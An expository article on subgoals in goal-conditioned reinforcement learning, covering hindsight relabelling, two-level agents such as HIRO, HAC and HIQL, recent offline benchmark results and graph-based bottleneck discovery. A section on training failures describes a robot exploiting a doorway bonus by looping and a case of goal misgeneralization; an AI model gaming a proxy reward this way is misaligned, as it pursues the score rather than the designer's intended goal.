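# Learned subgoals in goal-conditioned agents

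## What goal-conditioned agents and subgoals are

A goal-conditioned agent is a learning system that receives a description of an outcome to bring about, along with its view of the current situation. One trained robot arm can then put a cube on the left or right of the table, depending on the goal it receives, without retraining. Researchers build such agents mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour through trial and error, guided by a numerical score. When the goal is many steps away, an agent seldom reaches it by trial and error, and it often does better if it first aims for a nearer target, called a subgoal. Designers can write subgoals by hand or have the system learn them during training.

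### A robot in four rooms

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) illustrated the basic ideas with a small grid world, and researchers still use versions of it as a test, for instance in *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (2026). Four rooms, A, B, C and D clockwise from the top left, form a square, with a doorway one cell wide between each pair of neighbours. A robot starts in room A and has to reach a particular cell in room C, diagonally opposite, so it must cross either B or D.

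The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. Here it is just the cell the robot occupies; for a real robot it would include joint angles and the positions of objects. The *actions* are up, down, left and right. In the 1999 version, a move succeeds with probability two thirds and otherwise slips in one of the other three directions, but the arithmetic here ignores slips. A *policy* is a rule that chooses an action in each state, and a *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states and actions. The *reward* is a number that follows each action. An action taken in the goal cell gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode; all other actions give 0. The *discount factor*, written γ, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9.

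A *value function* gives the expected discounted reward from each state under a given policy. Suppose the shortest route takes four moves to the A–B doorway, five more to the B–C doorway and three more to the goal. Under the best policy, the starting cell has value 0.9¹² (about 0.28), the A–B doorway 0.9⁸ (about 0.43) and the goal cell 1. Values rise along the route, so a robot that has them only needs to step to the neighbouring cell with the highest value.

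Most of the computation goes into finding the values. Sutton and colleagues used a planning method that spreads values outwards from the goal by one cell per sweep over the grid. When they gave the planner ready-made behaviours that take the robot from anywhere in a room to one of its doorways, the values spread one room per sweep. With a doorway as the goal, two sweeps covered the whole grid.

### The goal as an input

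In this set-up the goal is part of the reward, so moving it to room D makes every value outdated. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) presented a method for goals that change. It estimates the expected number of steps to goal g for an agent that takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The count is zero if s is already g; otherwise it is one plus the expected count from the next state. The result is a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes the current state and the goal and returns an action.

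Each move can teach such an agent about many goals. A step from one cell to the next gives the robot information about how to reach every cell on the grid, whichever one it was heading for. In a companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling reports that updating all goals after each move let the agent learn to reach changing goals with about a tenth of the data needed by ordinary Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state.

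A goal-conditioned agent that stores its values in a table needs an entry for every combination of state, action and goal, so the table grows with the square of the number of states. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced the table with a function V(s, g) that a neural network can learn. In one of their designs, one network turns the state into a vector, another turns the goal into a vector, and the inner product of the two gives the value. In a four-room environment, they trained the function on correct values for goals in three of the rooms, and it then guided the agent to goals in the fourth. This transfer depended on the network sharing features between states and goals, and on training that had already included the fourth room's cells as states.

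### Probability and temporal distance

The goal-conditioned reward needs no human judgement about what counts as close. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, set it to (1 − γ) times the probability that the next state is the goal. Write Q(s, a, g) for the value of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. Adding up the discounted rewards gives

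Q(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) × (p₁ + γp₂ + γ²p₃ + …)

where p₁ is the probability of being at the goal one step later, p₂ the probability of being there two steps later, and so on. The weights sum to one, so Q is itself a probability. Stop the agent after a random number of steps, with short waits likelier than long ones, and Q is the chance of finding it at the goal. At γ = 0.9 the stop comes after ten steps on average. (In continuous spaces, read probability density for probability.) An agent that maximises this quantity gets to the goal soon and stays there. The reformulation is useful because, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out, any method for estimating probabilities now becomes a method for estimating values.

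Another convention counts only the first arrival. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury et al., 2026) defines the value as the expectation of γ^T, where T is the arrival time. The four-room values above use the same definition. If the environment is deterministic, the best arrival time is the length of the shortest route, d(s, g), and the value is γ^d. This d is the *temporal distance*, the number of steps a policy needs to get from one state to another.

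Shortest routes obey the triangle inequality. A route through any state w is at least as long as the shortest route, so d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g), or in terms of values, V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g). The two sides are equal exactly when w lies on a shortest route. The value from the start to the A–B doorway is 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and the value from the doorway to the goal is 0.43. Their product is 0.28, which equals the value of the whole trip. The doorway is a good subgoal because going through it does not lengthen the trip, and the agent can learn the two short legs separately.

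Unlike everyday distance, temporal distance can depend on direction. If the A–B door opened only one way, the trip back would have to go through C and D. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) proves that no symmetric measure can represent such a case exactly. Temporal distance also depends on which policy takes the steps. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the distance under the best policy from the distance under the policy that collected the data. If a robot wandered while recording, the second distance is much longer than the first.

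Random transitions also make the distance to a goal harder to estimate. Chowdhury and colleagues give the example of a teleporter that drops the agent, with equal probability, either one step from the goal or at the far end of a ten-step corridor. The shortest possible route takes two steps, but at γ = 0.99 the true value corresponds to a distance of about 6.4. A method that chains together observed transitions, as if the agent could choose among them, estimates two steps however much data it gets.

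### Hindsight relabelling

Early in training, an agent fails at almost every attempt, and if it is rewarded only for success, it learns almost nothing from these failures. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) compare this to a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. *Hindsight relabelling* uses this idea by treating a state that the agent did reach as if it had been the goal.

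A robot might set out for room C and run out of time at the A–B doorway after four moves. Andrychowicz and colleagues use a reward of −1 for a move that ends away from the goal and 0 for one that ends at it, so each of the robot's moves would earn −1.

| Move | Where it ends | Reward, goal in room C | Reward, goal at the A–B doorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | room A | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | room A | −1 | −1 |
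| 3 | room A, beside the doorway | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | A–B doorway | −1 | 0 |

Under the original goal every move scores the same, so the record doesn't show which moves were good. The training program therefore makes a copy in which the doorway replaces the goal in room C, and recomputes the rewards. It stores both versions in memory, and the learning algorithm trains on both. From the copy, the algorithm learns that these moves lead from the starting cell to the doorway. It still hasn't learned the way to C, but the next attempt can start from a better position.

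The substitution is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not how the world responds to them. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) states that the usual version assumes the reward only distinguishes success from failure and a known function maps each state to the goal it achieves. The learning algorithm must also be *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen, since a robot aiming for the doorway might have moved differently.

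Relabelling can greatly improve performance. In one experiment, the agent had to turn a string of bits into a target string by flipping one bit at a time. A standard algorithm could solve the task with at most 13 bits, but adding relabelling raised this to 50. Andrychowicz and colleagues also observe that the substituted goals grow harder on their own, because a better agent ends its failed attempts in places that are harder to reach. But relabelling is biased when outcomes depend partly on chance. The substitute goal comes from the outcome that happened to occur, so the action gets credit for luck. Chowdhury and colleagues reweight the relabelled goals to correct for this.

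### What "learned subgoal" can mean

Relabelling can teach a robot to reach the doorway between A and B, but it does not make the robot choose that doorway as a subgoal on its way to C. Different agents use different mechanisms to choose subgoals.

In a two-level agent, a *high-level policy* sets a subgoal every *k* steps, and a *low-level policy* chooses actions to reach it. The trained high-level policy outputs the subgoal explicitly, so an engineer can print it out.

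Other agents have no component trained to produce subgoals and instead calculate them from a learned *representation*, the vector of numbers a network produces from a state or goal. They may search a graph of visited states or apply a formula. Subgoals that form a planned sequence are called *waypoints*. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula, and its agent learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without any reward along the way. Strong exploration methods did not reach a single successful state in a billion steps. The agent's waypoints are vectors and do not come with images of the partly built tower.

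Subgoals are hardest to identify in an agent whose single network maps state and goal directly to actions. The network has no designated place for a subgoal, but the agent may still head for the A–B doorway as steadily as if there were one. Calling the doorway a subgoal is therefore an inference from the agent's behaviour or the network's internal activity. Passing through the doorway is weak evidence, because the agent can't leave room A without going through a doorway. It would be better evidence if a robot still headed for the doorway after someone had opened a more convenient gap in the wall.

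An agent also doesn't have to reach its subgoals. In her companion paper, Kaelbling divides a grid into regions around fixed landmarks and has the agent aim for the next landmark on the route. The agent switches to a new landmark whenever it enters a new region, so it rarely reaches any of them. In her tests, this agent learned faster at first but ended up slightly worse than the one without landmarks, partly because the landmarks constrained its paths.

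### Means and ends

An *instrumental goal* is an outcome that an agent pursues because it leads to something else, while a *terminal goal* is one that it pursues for its own sake. In the four rooms, the A–B doorway gives no reward, and its value of 0.43 comes entirely from what lies beyond it. If someone bricks up the B–C doorway, that value drops, and a robot that pursues the A–B doorway only as a means should turn round and go through D.

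Sutton and colleagues turned this into a procedure. On its way to a doorway, the robot compares the value of carrying on with the value of switching to another behaviour, and switches if that is worth more. They extended the standard proof that such changes improve a policy to cover this case. In their experiments, when the goal was in the middle of a room, planning with the doorway behaviours alone could never completely solve the task because these behaviours end at doorways, so the planner also needed single moves.

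Whether a target is an end or a means can depend on which part of the agent is being described. A low-level policy rewarded for reaching a doorway gains no reward by going further, so the doorway is an end for that policy. It is still a means for the agent as a whole, as long as the high-level policy keeps issuing new targets.

### Three ways for training to go wrong

Suppose a trained robot is sent to a charger in room C, but it lingers near the doorway between rooms B and C and never reaches the charger. The fault could lie in any of three places.

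The representation may leave out something that matters or include something that doesn't. If the network gives the doorway and the charger almost the same vector, a robot at the doorway counts as having reached the charger. If the vectors mostly encode floor colour, two cells of the same colour get similar vectors even if walls separate them. The representation can also easily lose direction. Park and colleagues note that a plain inner product between two state vectors is the same in either order, so it cannot represent a one-way door. They add a learned rotation to break the symmetry.

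The reward may also be at fault. A *proxy reward* is the reward used in training when it differs from what the designer wants. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for each entry into a doorway, to encourage progress. Three moves from the charger, going on is worth 0.73, but stepping out of the doorway and back in forever is worth about 0.95. Rewards for closeness can also mislead. If a robot in room A earned more the nearer it stood to room C in a straight line, it could be rewarded for pressing itself into a corner with no door. Adding such rewards, known as shaping, can help learning, but *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) warns that they may bias a policy towards worse behaviour, and Andrychowicz and colleagues found that their agents learned better from a reward based only on success or failure.

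An agent can also fail when its representation and reward are both sound, because the training distribution left the goal ambiguous. If the charger stood in the B–C doorway in every training episode, "go to the charger" and "go to that doorway" always earned the same reward, so the data didn't favour the intended goal. If the charger is then moved and the robot goes competently to the empty doorway, this is a case of *goal misgeneralization*. A gap in the training goals does not always cause this, as the successful transfer to an unseen fourth room shows. The problem arises when two different goals fit the training data equally well. Moving the charger around during training would distinguish the two goals, but it would not fix a reward that includes a bonus for doorways.

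## How a high-level policy learns to set subgoals

An agent with exact values could reach any goal without subgoals, by always moving to the neighbouring state with the highest value. But learned values contain errors, and when the goal is far away, even small errors can make a worse neighbour look better. A two-level agent avoids some of these close comparisons because its high-level policy picks a target a moderate distance away and its low-level policy handles the steps in between.

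### Why distant goals are hard

Suppose the value of a state is γ^d, where d is the number of steps to the goal and γ is 0.99. A state 500 steps from the goal has a value of about 0.00657, and a state 499 steps away has 0.00664, a difference of 0.00007. States 25 and 24 steps away have values of 0.778 and 0.786, a difference of 0.008. If the learned values are off by 0.001 in either direction, the agent still moves the right way near the goal, but its choice 500 steps away is little better than random.

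Rescaling the values doesn't help. Many methods give a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, which makes the value 500 steps from the goal −99.3 instead of nearly zero. Moving one step closer still changes that value by only 0.007, while a 1% error in it would be about 150 times as large.

*HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) explains that the differences are so small because a wrong step does little harm when the agent can correct it with the next one. Errors in the estimated values also tend to grow with distance from the goal, because a learning algorithm usually estimates the value of a state from its own estimate for the next state, and the mistakes accumulate. In maze tests, Park and colleagues found that the learned values became noisier as the goal got further away.

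The high-level policy can rank candidate subgoals more easily when they are further apart. When the agent is 500 steps from the goal, a subgoal 25 steps nearer the goal has a value of 0.0084, and one 25 steps further away has a value of 0.0051. This difference is about fifty times the difference between the values at 499 and 500 steps. Once the high-level policy has picked a subgoal, the low-level policy only compares states about 25 steps from that subgoal, where each step changes the value noticeably.

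### The two-level loop

The high-level policy takes in the current state and the final goal and outputs a subgoal. For the next k steps, the low-level policy chooses actions based on the current state and that subgoal. The high-level policy then outputs a new subgoal, usually even if the agent hasn't reached the old one. With k = 25, a 500-step episode needs only 20 high-level decisions.

The low-level policy receives more reward the closer it gets to the subgoal, while the high-level policy receives the total task reward from the k steps. In training, the subgoal counts as the high-level policy's action, and everything that happens during the k steps counts as the environment's response.

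Designs of this kind go back to the "feudal" agents of Dayan and Hinton (1992), in which a manager sets tasks for a worker. FeUdal Networks (2017) revived the idea with neural networks and expressed subgoals in a learned representation. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that representation. In their agent, HIRO, a subgoal is simply a desired change in the robot's observed position. If sₜ is the position at step t and gₜ the desired change, the low-level reward is

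r = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

which is the remaining distance to the target with a minus sign. After each step, HIRO subtracts the movement already made, so that the target stays in the same place. If the subgoal is three metres east and the robot has walked one, the subgoal becomes two metres east.

This reward lets the low-level policy start learning before either policy has made any progress on the task. Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, that had to push a block out of its way or use one as a bridge. HIRO learned such tasks from a few million steps, equivalent to a few days of real-time interaction. Director (2022) later combined the two levels with a learned model of the environment.

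### Stale data

Each improvement in the low-level policy changes what a given subgoal leads to. Suppose the high-level policy in the four-room grid sets the A–B doorway as the subgoal early in training. The low-level policy is still unreliable, and after k steps the robot is in a corner of room A. The memory then holds a record in which the subgoal "A–B doorway" led to a corner and earned no reward. Later the low-level policy reaches the doorway reliably, but the old record still counts against that subgoal.

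Discarding old records would solve the problem but require collecting far more data. HIRO and another method, HAC, both keep the records and relabel them. They replace the subgoal, which is the high-level policy's action, whereas ordinary hindsight relabelling replaces the final goal.

HIRO looks for the subgoal that would make the current low-level policy most likely to repeat the recorded actions. It tries ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change in position that occurred, and eight random variations around that change. It compares the recorded actions with those the current policy would choose under each candidate, and keeps the candidate with the smallest total squared difference.

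*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) introduced Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC). HAC replaces the subgoal the high-level policy chose with the state the robot reached, as if the high-level policy had chosen that state and a perfect low-level policy had gone there.

| Version of the record | Subgoal | Where the robot ended up |
|---|---|---|
| As collected | A–B doorway | corner of room A |
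| HIRO | the candidate that best fits the moves under the current low-level policy | corner of room A |
| HAC | corner of room A | corner of room A |

HIRO's relabeled subgoals can go out of date again because they depend on the current low-level policy. HAC chooses them as if the low-level policy were perfect, and they stay valid because that standard does not change. For the same reason, HAC's high-level reward depends only on whether the robot reached the final goal, not on the path it took. This stability let Levy and colleagues train three levels at once. In all their tasks, agents with three levels outperformed agents with two, and both clearly outperformed agents with one.

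The evidence on whether HIRO's or HAC's relabelling method works better is mixed. Levy and colleagues report that HAC beat HIRO on three simulated robotics tasks, which they attribute to hindsight, which helps when rewards are rare. But they compared whole agents, so HAC's advantage may come from components other than its relabelling. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the relabelling methods on a U-shaped ant maze and found that HIRO's worked better than HAC's, though both led to faster learning than no relabelling. That result comes from a single maze, with about five runs per method.

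### HIQL: one value function for both levels

Unlike HIRO and HAC, which learn while acting, HIQL (Hierarchical Implicit Q-Learning) learns offline from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. It avoids the stale-data problem because it takes its training subgoals from the recordings. The state k steps later in a trajectory serves as both the subgoal and its result, much as in HAC's relabelled records.

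HIQL trains one value function, V(s, g), and derives both policies from it. The reward is 0 at the goal and −1 elsewhere, so values nearer zero mean shorter trips. For each recorded move from s to s′, and for goals that include later states of the same trajectory, the training program computes the error

x = r(s, g) + γV(s′, g) − V(s, g)

and minimises |τ − 1(x < 0)| × x², where 1(x < 0) equals 1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.9, a next state that turns out better than predicted counts nine times as much as one that turns out worse. The learned value therefore leans towards the best continuation in the data. An ordinary average would include all the wandering of whoever collected it.

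The high-level policy learns by maximising

J_high = E[exp(β(V(sₜ₊ₖ, g) − V(sₜ, g))) × log π_high(sₜ₊ₖ | sₜ, g)]

and the low-level policy by maximising

J_low = E[exp(β(V(sₜ₊₁, sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ, sₜ₊ₖ))) × log π_low(aₜ | sₜ, sₜ₊ₖ)]

where E is the average over the data. Both are forms of weighted imitation. The log term makes the recorded choice more likely, and the exponential sets how strongly. The value difference in the exponent is called the *advantage*. In J_high the "choice" is the state k steps later, and its weight depends on how much closer it is to the final goal. In J_low the choice is an ordinary action, and its weight depends on progress towards the subgoal.

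Suppose a state's value is minus the number of steps left to the goal, and β is 0.1. A recorded stretch that ends 20 steps nearer the goal gets a weight of e² (about 7.4), and one that ends 10 steps further away gets e⁻¹ (about 0.37). The high-level policy therefore imitates the first about twenty times as strongly, and its training never requires evaluating a subgoal outside the recorded data.

Only the low-level policy's objective, J_low, includes actions, so the value function and the high-level policy can learn from recordings without action labels, such as video. When Park and colleagues kept the action labels on a quarter of the trajectories, the success rate in a large ant maze stayed at about 88%, but in a larger maze it fell from 53% to 38%. When the observations are camera images, the high-level policy outputs a compact vector taken from inside the value network instead of a whole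 image.

#### The argument about noise

Park and colleagues support the design with a calculation. An agent stands on a line, T steps from its goal, and can move one step left or right. The true value is minus the distance, and the learned value contains a random error proportional to it, with a standard deviation of σ times the true value. An agent without a hierarchy, called a *flat* agent, compares the two neighbouring states. It picks the wrong one with probability

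Φ(−√2 / (σ√(T² + 1)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A two-level agent first compares the states k steps to either side and then takes one step towards the better one. Its probability of error is at most

Φ(−√2 / (σ√((T/k)² + 1))) + Φ(−√2 / (σ√(k² + 1)))

The first term accounts for choosing a wrong subgoal, and the second for taking a wrong step towards it. With T = 100 and σ = 0.1, the flat agent goes the wrong way 44% of the time. For a two-level agent with k = 10, the bound is 16%. The error is again 44% at k = 1, where the high-level policy faces the original problem, and at k = 100, where the low-level policy does.

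The calculation assumes errors at different states are independent. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail for a neural network, because its output varies smoothly. If the values of two neighbouring states are wrong by similar amounts, the errors partly cancel when the agent compares them, and the flat agent does better than the formula predicts.

In mazes not seen during training, HIQL chose the correct action 60% of the time for goals at least 50 steps away, compared with 48% for a flat policy from the same family of methods. Over all goals, the figures were 68% and 60%, so HIQL's advantage was larger at long range, as the argument implies.

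The same pattern appears in success rates. HIQL reached 88% in a large ant maze, against 51% for the flat policy, and 53% against 22% in the largest maze. In a task with a simulated robot arm, HIQL's average score was more than five times the flat policy's, but the standard deviation of HIQL's scores was almost as large as their average.

#### Optimism when the environment is random

HIQL's value function takes states but not actions as input, so its estimates do not distinguish good actions from good luck. If the same state sometimes leads to a good outcome and sometimes to a bad one, the asymmetric loss gives more weight to the good one, as if the agent could choose it. Park and colleagues note that the method is unbiased only in deterministic environments.

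In the earlier teleporter example, HIQL would assign the entrance almost the value it would have if every jump landed beside the goal. The high-level objective would add to this bias because it gives a high weight to recordings in which the jump did land there. The resulting policy could choose that landing place as its subgoal, although no action reliably reaches it.

### Subgoals the low-level policy cannot reach

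A high-level policy can set impossible subgoals even without randomness, and HAC's relabelling makes this more likely. Every relabelled record pairs a subgoal with a state the robot reached, so these records contain no failures to discourage the policy from setting a subgoal on the far side of the maze. HAC therefore also penalises the high-level policy for subgoals that the low-level policy fails to reach.

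An *adjacency constraint* restricts subgoals to states within k steps of the current one, or penalizes those estimated to be farther away. In a deterministic environment, the agent can in principle still take a shortest route under this restriction, because any shortest route of more than k steps passes through a state exactly k steps away, which can serve as the subgoal. In practice the agent needs an estimate of temporal distance, since straight-line distance would allow a point just behind a wall. If the estimate is wrong, the constraint can allow unreachable subgoals or exclude useful ones.

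HIQL has a mild form of this protection because its high-level policy learns to imitate states that followed k steps later in the data. The policy can still output states that no trajectory contains. In *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) plotted the subgoals of a HIQL variant in a giant ant maze and found that they often ran into walls or got stuck in local peaks of the value function.

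### Recent offline methods

Researchers now commonly test such methods on OGBench, a benchmark for offline goal-conditioned learning that has the same lead author as HIQL, Seohong Park. It includes mazes of several sizes for a point mass, an ant and a humanoid robot, as well as tasks in which a robot arm stacks cubes or operates drawers and windows. A noisy expert collects the "navigate" data by moving through the maze from one random goal to the next. Each task has five fixed start-goal pairs, and the score is the average success rate.

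Several methods from 2026 keep HIQL's general approach but change how the agent picks subgoals. In *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Choi, Lee and Seo (2026) criticise earlier hierarchies for setting only one subgoal at a time, for using a low-level policy that does not take the final goal into account, and for learning the two policies separately, so that training cannot correct them together.

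Their agent uses a single network that outputs the most distant subgoal first, then nearer ones, and finally the action. Each output feeds into the next, and the network also receives the final goal throughout. A shared value function supplies the weights for imitation, as in HIQL. Scores rose from 65% to 78% for the ant in the giant maze and from 38% to 78% on Scene, where a robot arm may have to unlock, open and close things in the right order.

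A longer chain of subgoals was not always better. Two subgoals worked best in the giant ant maze, but one was best for Scene and a two-cube task. The improvement on those last two tasks therefore can't come from planning several subgoals. It more likely comes from the constant access to the final goal and the shared training.

In *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Ke, He and colleagues (2026) use the noise argument to criticize the fixed step size k. In the example above, if k stays at 10 while the distance grows from 100 to 1,000 steps, the chance of picking a subgoal in the wrong direction rises from 8% to 44%. Ke and colleagues prove that this chance approaches one half as the distance grows. They classify Strict Subgoal Execution, another 2026 method, as working at a fixed scale.

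One method starts from the final goal and works backwards. If the value function estimates that the goal is close enough, the agent pursues it directly. Otherwise, a planner proposes an intermediate state as the new target, and the check repeats. If each proposal halved the distance, a goal 400 steps away would lead to a target 25 steps away after four rounds. To train the planner, the method takes candidate states from the data and scores each one by the larger of two distances, from the current state to the candidate and from the candidate to the goal. The planner learns to imitate the candidates with low scores.

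In the giant maze for the point mass, this agent succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 46% for HIQL. Replacing the stopping rule with a fixed number of rounds lowered success to 69% with one round, 37% with two and 17% with three, presumably because planner errors add up or the targets end up too close. With random states from the data as subgoals, the agent never succeeded. On data designed to test stitching, it succeeded 57% of the time with the point mass, compared with 0% for HIQL. It never succeeded with the ant or the humanoid, while HIQL scored 2% with the ant and 0% with the humanoid.

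Zhang and colleagues go further and choose subgoals without the value function, to avoid the noisy comparisons that HIQL's high-level policy depends on. They use a diffusion-style generative model, which turns random noise into a plausible state k steps ahead. The model makes two predictions, one without the goal and one with it, and the agent amplifies the difference between them by a factor ω, the guidance strength.

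According to the paper's analysis, this reduces errors only if the generator picks the wrong direction less often than the value function would. The paper also proves that guidance amounts to favouring subgoals with a high value under the policy that collected the data, so the generator still contains a form of implicit value estimate.

The experiments also show that the most reachable subgoals are not always the most useful. At ω = 1 in the giant ant maze, 69% of the proposed subgoals were valid states that the low-level policy then reached, but the agent completed only 46% of its tasks. At ω = 3, the share of subgoals reached fell to 62%, while task completion rose to 69%. At ω = 10, the subgoals were so ambitious that only 41% were reached and task completion fell to 27%. An agent can evidently miss many subgoals and still complete its task, as long as the subgoals lead it in the right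 direction.

The table gives success rates in percent for the three methods, with HIQL's score in the same paper in brackets.

| Task | Choi and colleagues | Ke and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, giant maze | 79 (46) | 82 (46) | 43 (5) |
| Ant, giant maze | 78 (65) | 68 (65) | 69 (58) |
| Humanoid, giant maze | – | 42 (12) | 66 (5) |
| Scene | 78 (38) | 62 (38) | 63 (37) |

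The columns are hard to compare because HIQL's score varies between them. Zhang and colleagues reran the released code and got only 5% in the point-mass maze, where the other two papers list 46%. A ten-point lead of one new method over another could therefore come from differences in the test set-up. Each method's improvement over HIQL within its own paper is safer evidence.

Zhang and colleagues also tested OTA, a 2025 method that still chooses subgoals by value. OTA learns those values over stretches of many steps instead of one step at a time, so information about a distant goal passes through fewer estimates. It scored 81% in the giant humanoid maze and 69% in the giant point-mass maze, compared with 66% and 43% for the diffusion method. These results cast doubt on the team's diagnosis, because they suggest that choosing subgoals by value can work well at long range if the values are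 good enough. On average over all 18 tasks, however, the diffusion method led by 61% to 51%.

All of these changes concern the high-level policy. *Exploiting Local Dynamics Regularity for Reusable Skills in Offline Hierarchical RL* (Daval, Peri and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem in the low-level policy, which may have to relearn how to walk through a doorway in every room. Its method, CARL, gives similar representations to state-subgoal pairs that call for similar action sequences, wherever they occur. After training in four of 20 identical rooms, HIQL solved 8 of the other 16 without CARL and 12 with it. Adding CARL also improved HIQL on 20 of 22 OGBench tasks that don't use camera images.

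### Whether the hierarchy is necessary

A hierarchy could help for several reasons, though some of the benefits might be achievable without one. One possible reason is better exploration. An agent that tries random subgoals travels across a room, whereas one that tries random joint movements mostly twitches in place. A 2019 follow-up by Nachum et al., *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, attributed most of the benefit to this effect.

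Exploration cannot explain the offline results, because an offline agent does not explore. Ke and colleagues compared several agents that learn values in the same way. In the giant point-mass maze, a flat policy scored 0% and a two-level policy without their planner scored 46%. For the humanoid, the scores were 0% and 12%. Splitting the policy in two therefore helps even when the data are fixed.

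HIQL's explanation, noise in the values, fits these numbers but is probably incomplete. Park and colleagues also tested plain imitation, which copies the recorded actions without using values to judge them. In a large ant maze, flat imitation succeeded 20% of the time and two-level imitation 64%. Less noisy value comparisons cannot explain that gap, because imitation makes none. A simpler possibility is that recordings contain more information about how to reach a nearby state than a distant one. But two levels do not always help. In one version of the maze with camera images, two-level imitation succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 71% for flat imitation.

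Some recent flat policies match or beat HIQL. Zhou and Kao's method, SAW, uses policies that aim at subgoals to train a single policy that aims directly at the final goal. In tests by Choi and colleagues, SAW outscored HIQL on nine of ten tasks, though on one of them by only a single point. SAW scored 73% to HIQL's 65% in the giant ant maze, and 63% to 38% on Scene. In *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*, Zhang (2026) adds a reward at states along a recorded trajectory that seem to bring the agent closer to the goal, and reports that the resulting flat policy is competitive with hierarchical ones.

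These agents don't set subgoals when they act, but both methods use intermediate states during training. So an agent can do without a separate high-level policy once it is trained, but it remains unclear whether it could learn as well without intermediate targets. Flat methods without such targets did badly in the largest mazes. Goal-conditioned versions of implicit Q-learning, the algorithm HIQL builds on, scored 0% there with both the point mass and the ant. A flat method that builds the triangle inequality into its value function scored 68% with the point mass but only 14% with the ant.

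A hierarchy is a disadvantage in some tasks. When Choi and colleagues had a simulated arm move a single cube, flat implicit Q-learning succeeded 99% of the time and HIQL 41%. They attribute the gap to HIQL's low-level policy, which receives the current subgoal but not the cube's final goal position. Their own network, which receives the final goal at every step, scored 97%. Ke and colleagues found a similar gap on a different set of cube recordings, with 68% for the flat method and 23% for their own. They suggest that tasks involving precise contact do not break down into waypoints as naturally as maze navigation does.

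## Finding subgoals in the graph of visited states

Mazes are easy to break into waypoints because their walls leave only a few passages. An agent can find these passages from its own experience, often before it has a particular goal. It usually does this by building a graph in which each visited state is a node and each observed move is an edge. In the four-room grid, the graph has four dense groups of nodes that connect only at the doorways. Researchers call a state that links two otherwise separate regions a *bottleneck*, and many early methods for discovering subgoals searched for bottlenecks.

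### States that successful trajectories share

McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals*, looked for states that successful trajectories have in common. Suppose the robot starts in random cells of room A and has to reach a goal in room B. Successful trajectories cross room A in many ways, but nearly all go through the A–B doorway. Trajectories that fail because the robot never leaves room A do not include the doorway. McGovern and Barto scored states by *diverse density*, a measure that is high for a state found in all the successful trajectories and none of the failed ones.

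The start and the goal also appear in every successful trajectory and can score higher than the doorway, so the program has to exclude them. A strict version of the score rules out a doorway as soon as one failed trajectory crosses it, even if the robot only got lost afterwards. The agent must also succeed a few times before the program has successful trajectories to compare.

### Cuts and betweenness

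Graph methods don't need successes. One approach splits the graph into two parts by removing as few edges as possible. Suppose every room is five cells by five, with each doorway in the middle of its wall. Separating rooms A and D from rooms B and C means removing two edges, one at each connecting doorway. But cutting off a single corner cell also removes only two. A common remedy is to divide the number of removed edges by the number of states in the smaller part and choose the split with the lowest score. Cutting off the corner then scores 2, while separating the rooms scores 2/52, or about 0.04.

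*Identifying Useful Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning by Local Graph Partitioning* (Şimşek, Wolfe and Barto, 2004) applied this idea to a graph of only the agent's most recent moves. A robot that has just walked from room A to room B has a small graph with two dense regions joined by a thin link, so it can find the doorway without a map of the whole grid.

*Betweenness* measures how often a state lies on the way from somewhere to somewhere else. For each pair of other states s and t, let n(s, t) be the number of shortest routes between them and n(s, t; v) the number that pass through v. The betweenness of v is

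b(v) = Σ n(s, t; v) / n(s, t)

summed over all pairs. Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, proposed it as a generalisation of the bottleneck idea. The table counts the trips between different rooms that use the A–B doorway.

| Trips between | Pairs of cells | Pairs that use the A–B doorway |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 625 | 625 |
| A and C | 625 | 312.5 |
| B and D | 625 | 312.5 |
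| the other three pairs of rooms | 1,875 | 0 |
| all rooms | 3,750 | 1,250 |

The halves arise because trips between diagonally opposite rooms can go either way round. A third of all trips between rooms therefore pass through the doorway. Less than half as many pass through a cell in the centre of a room, and none pass through the corner farthest from the room's two doorways. The cells just inside a doorway score almost as high as the doorway itself, so a program should keep only one state from each cluster.

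### Eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian

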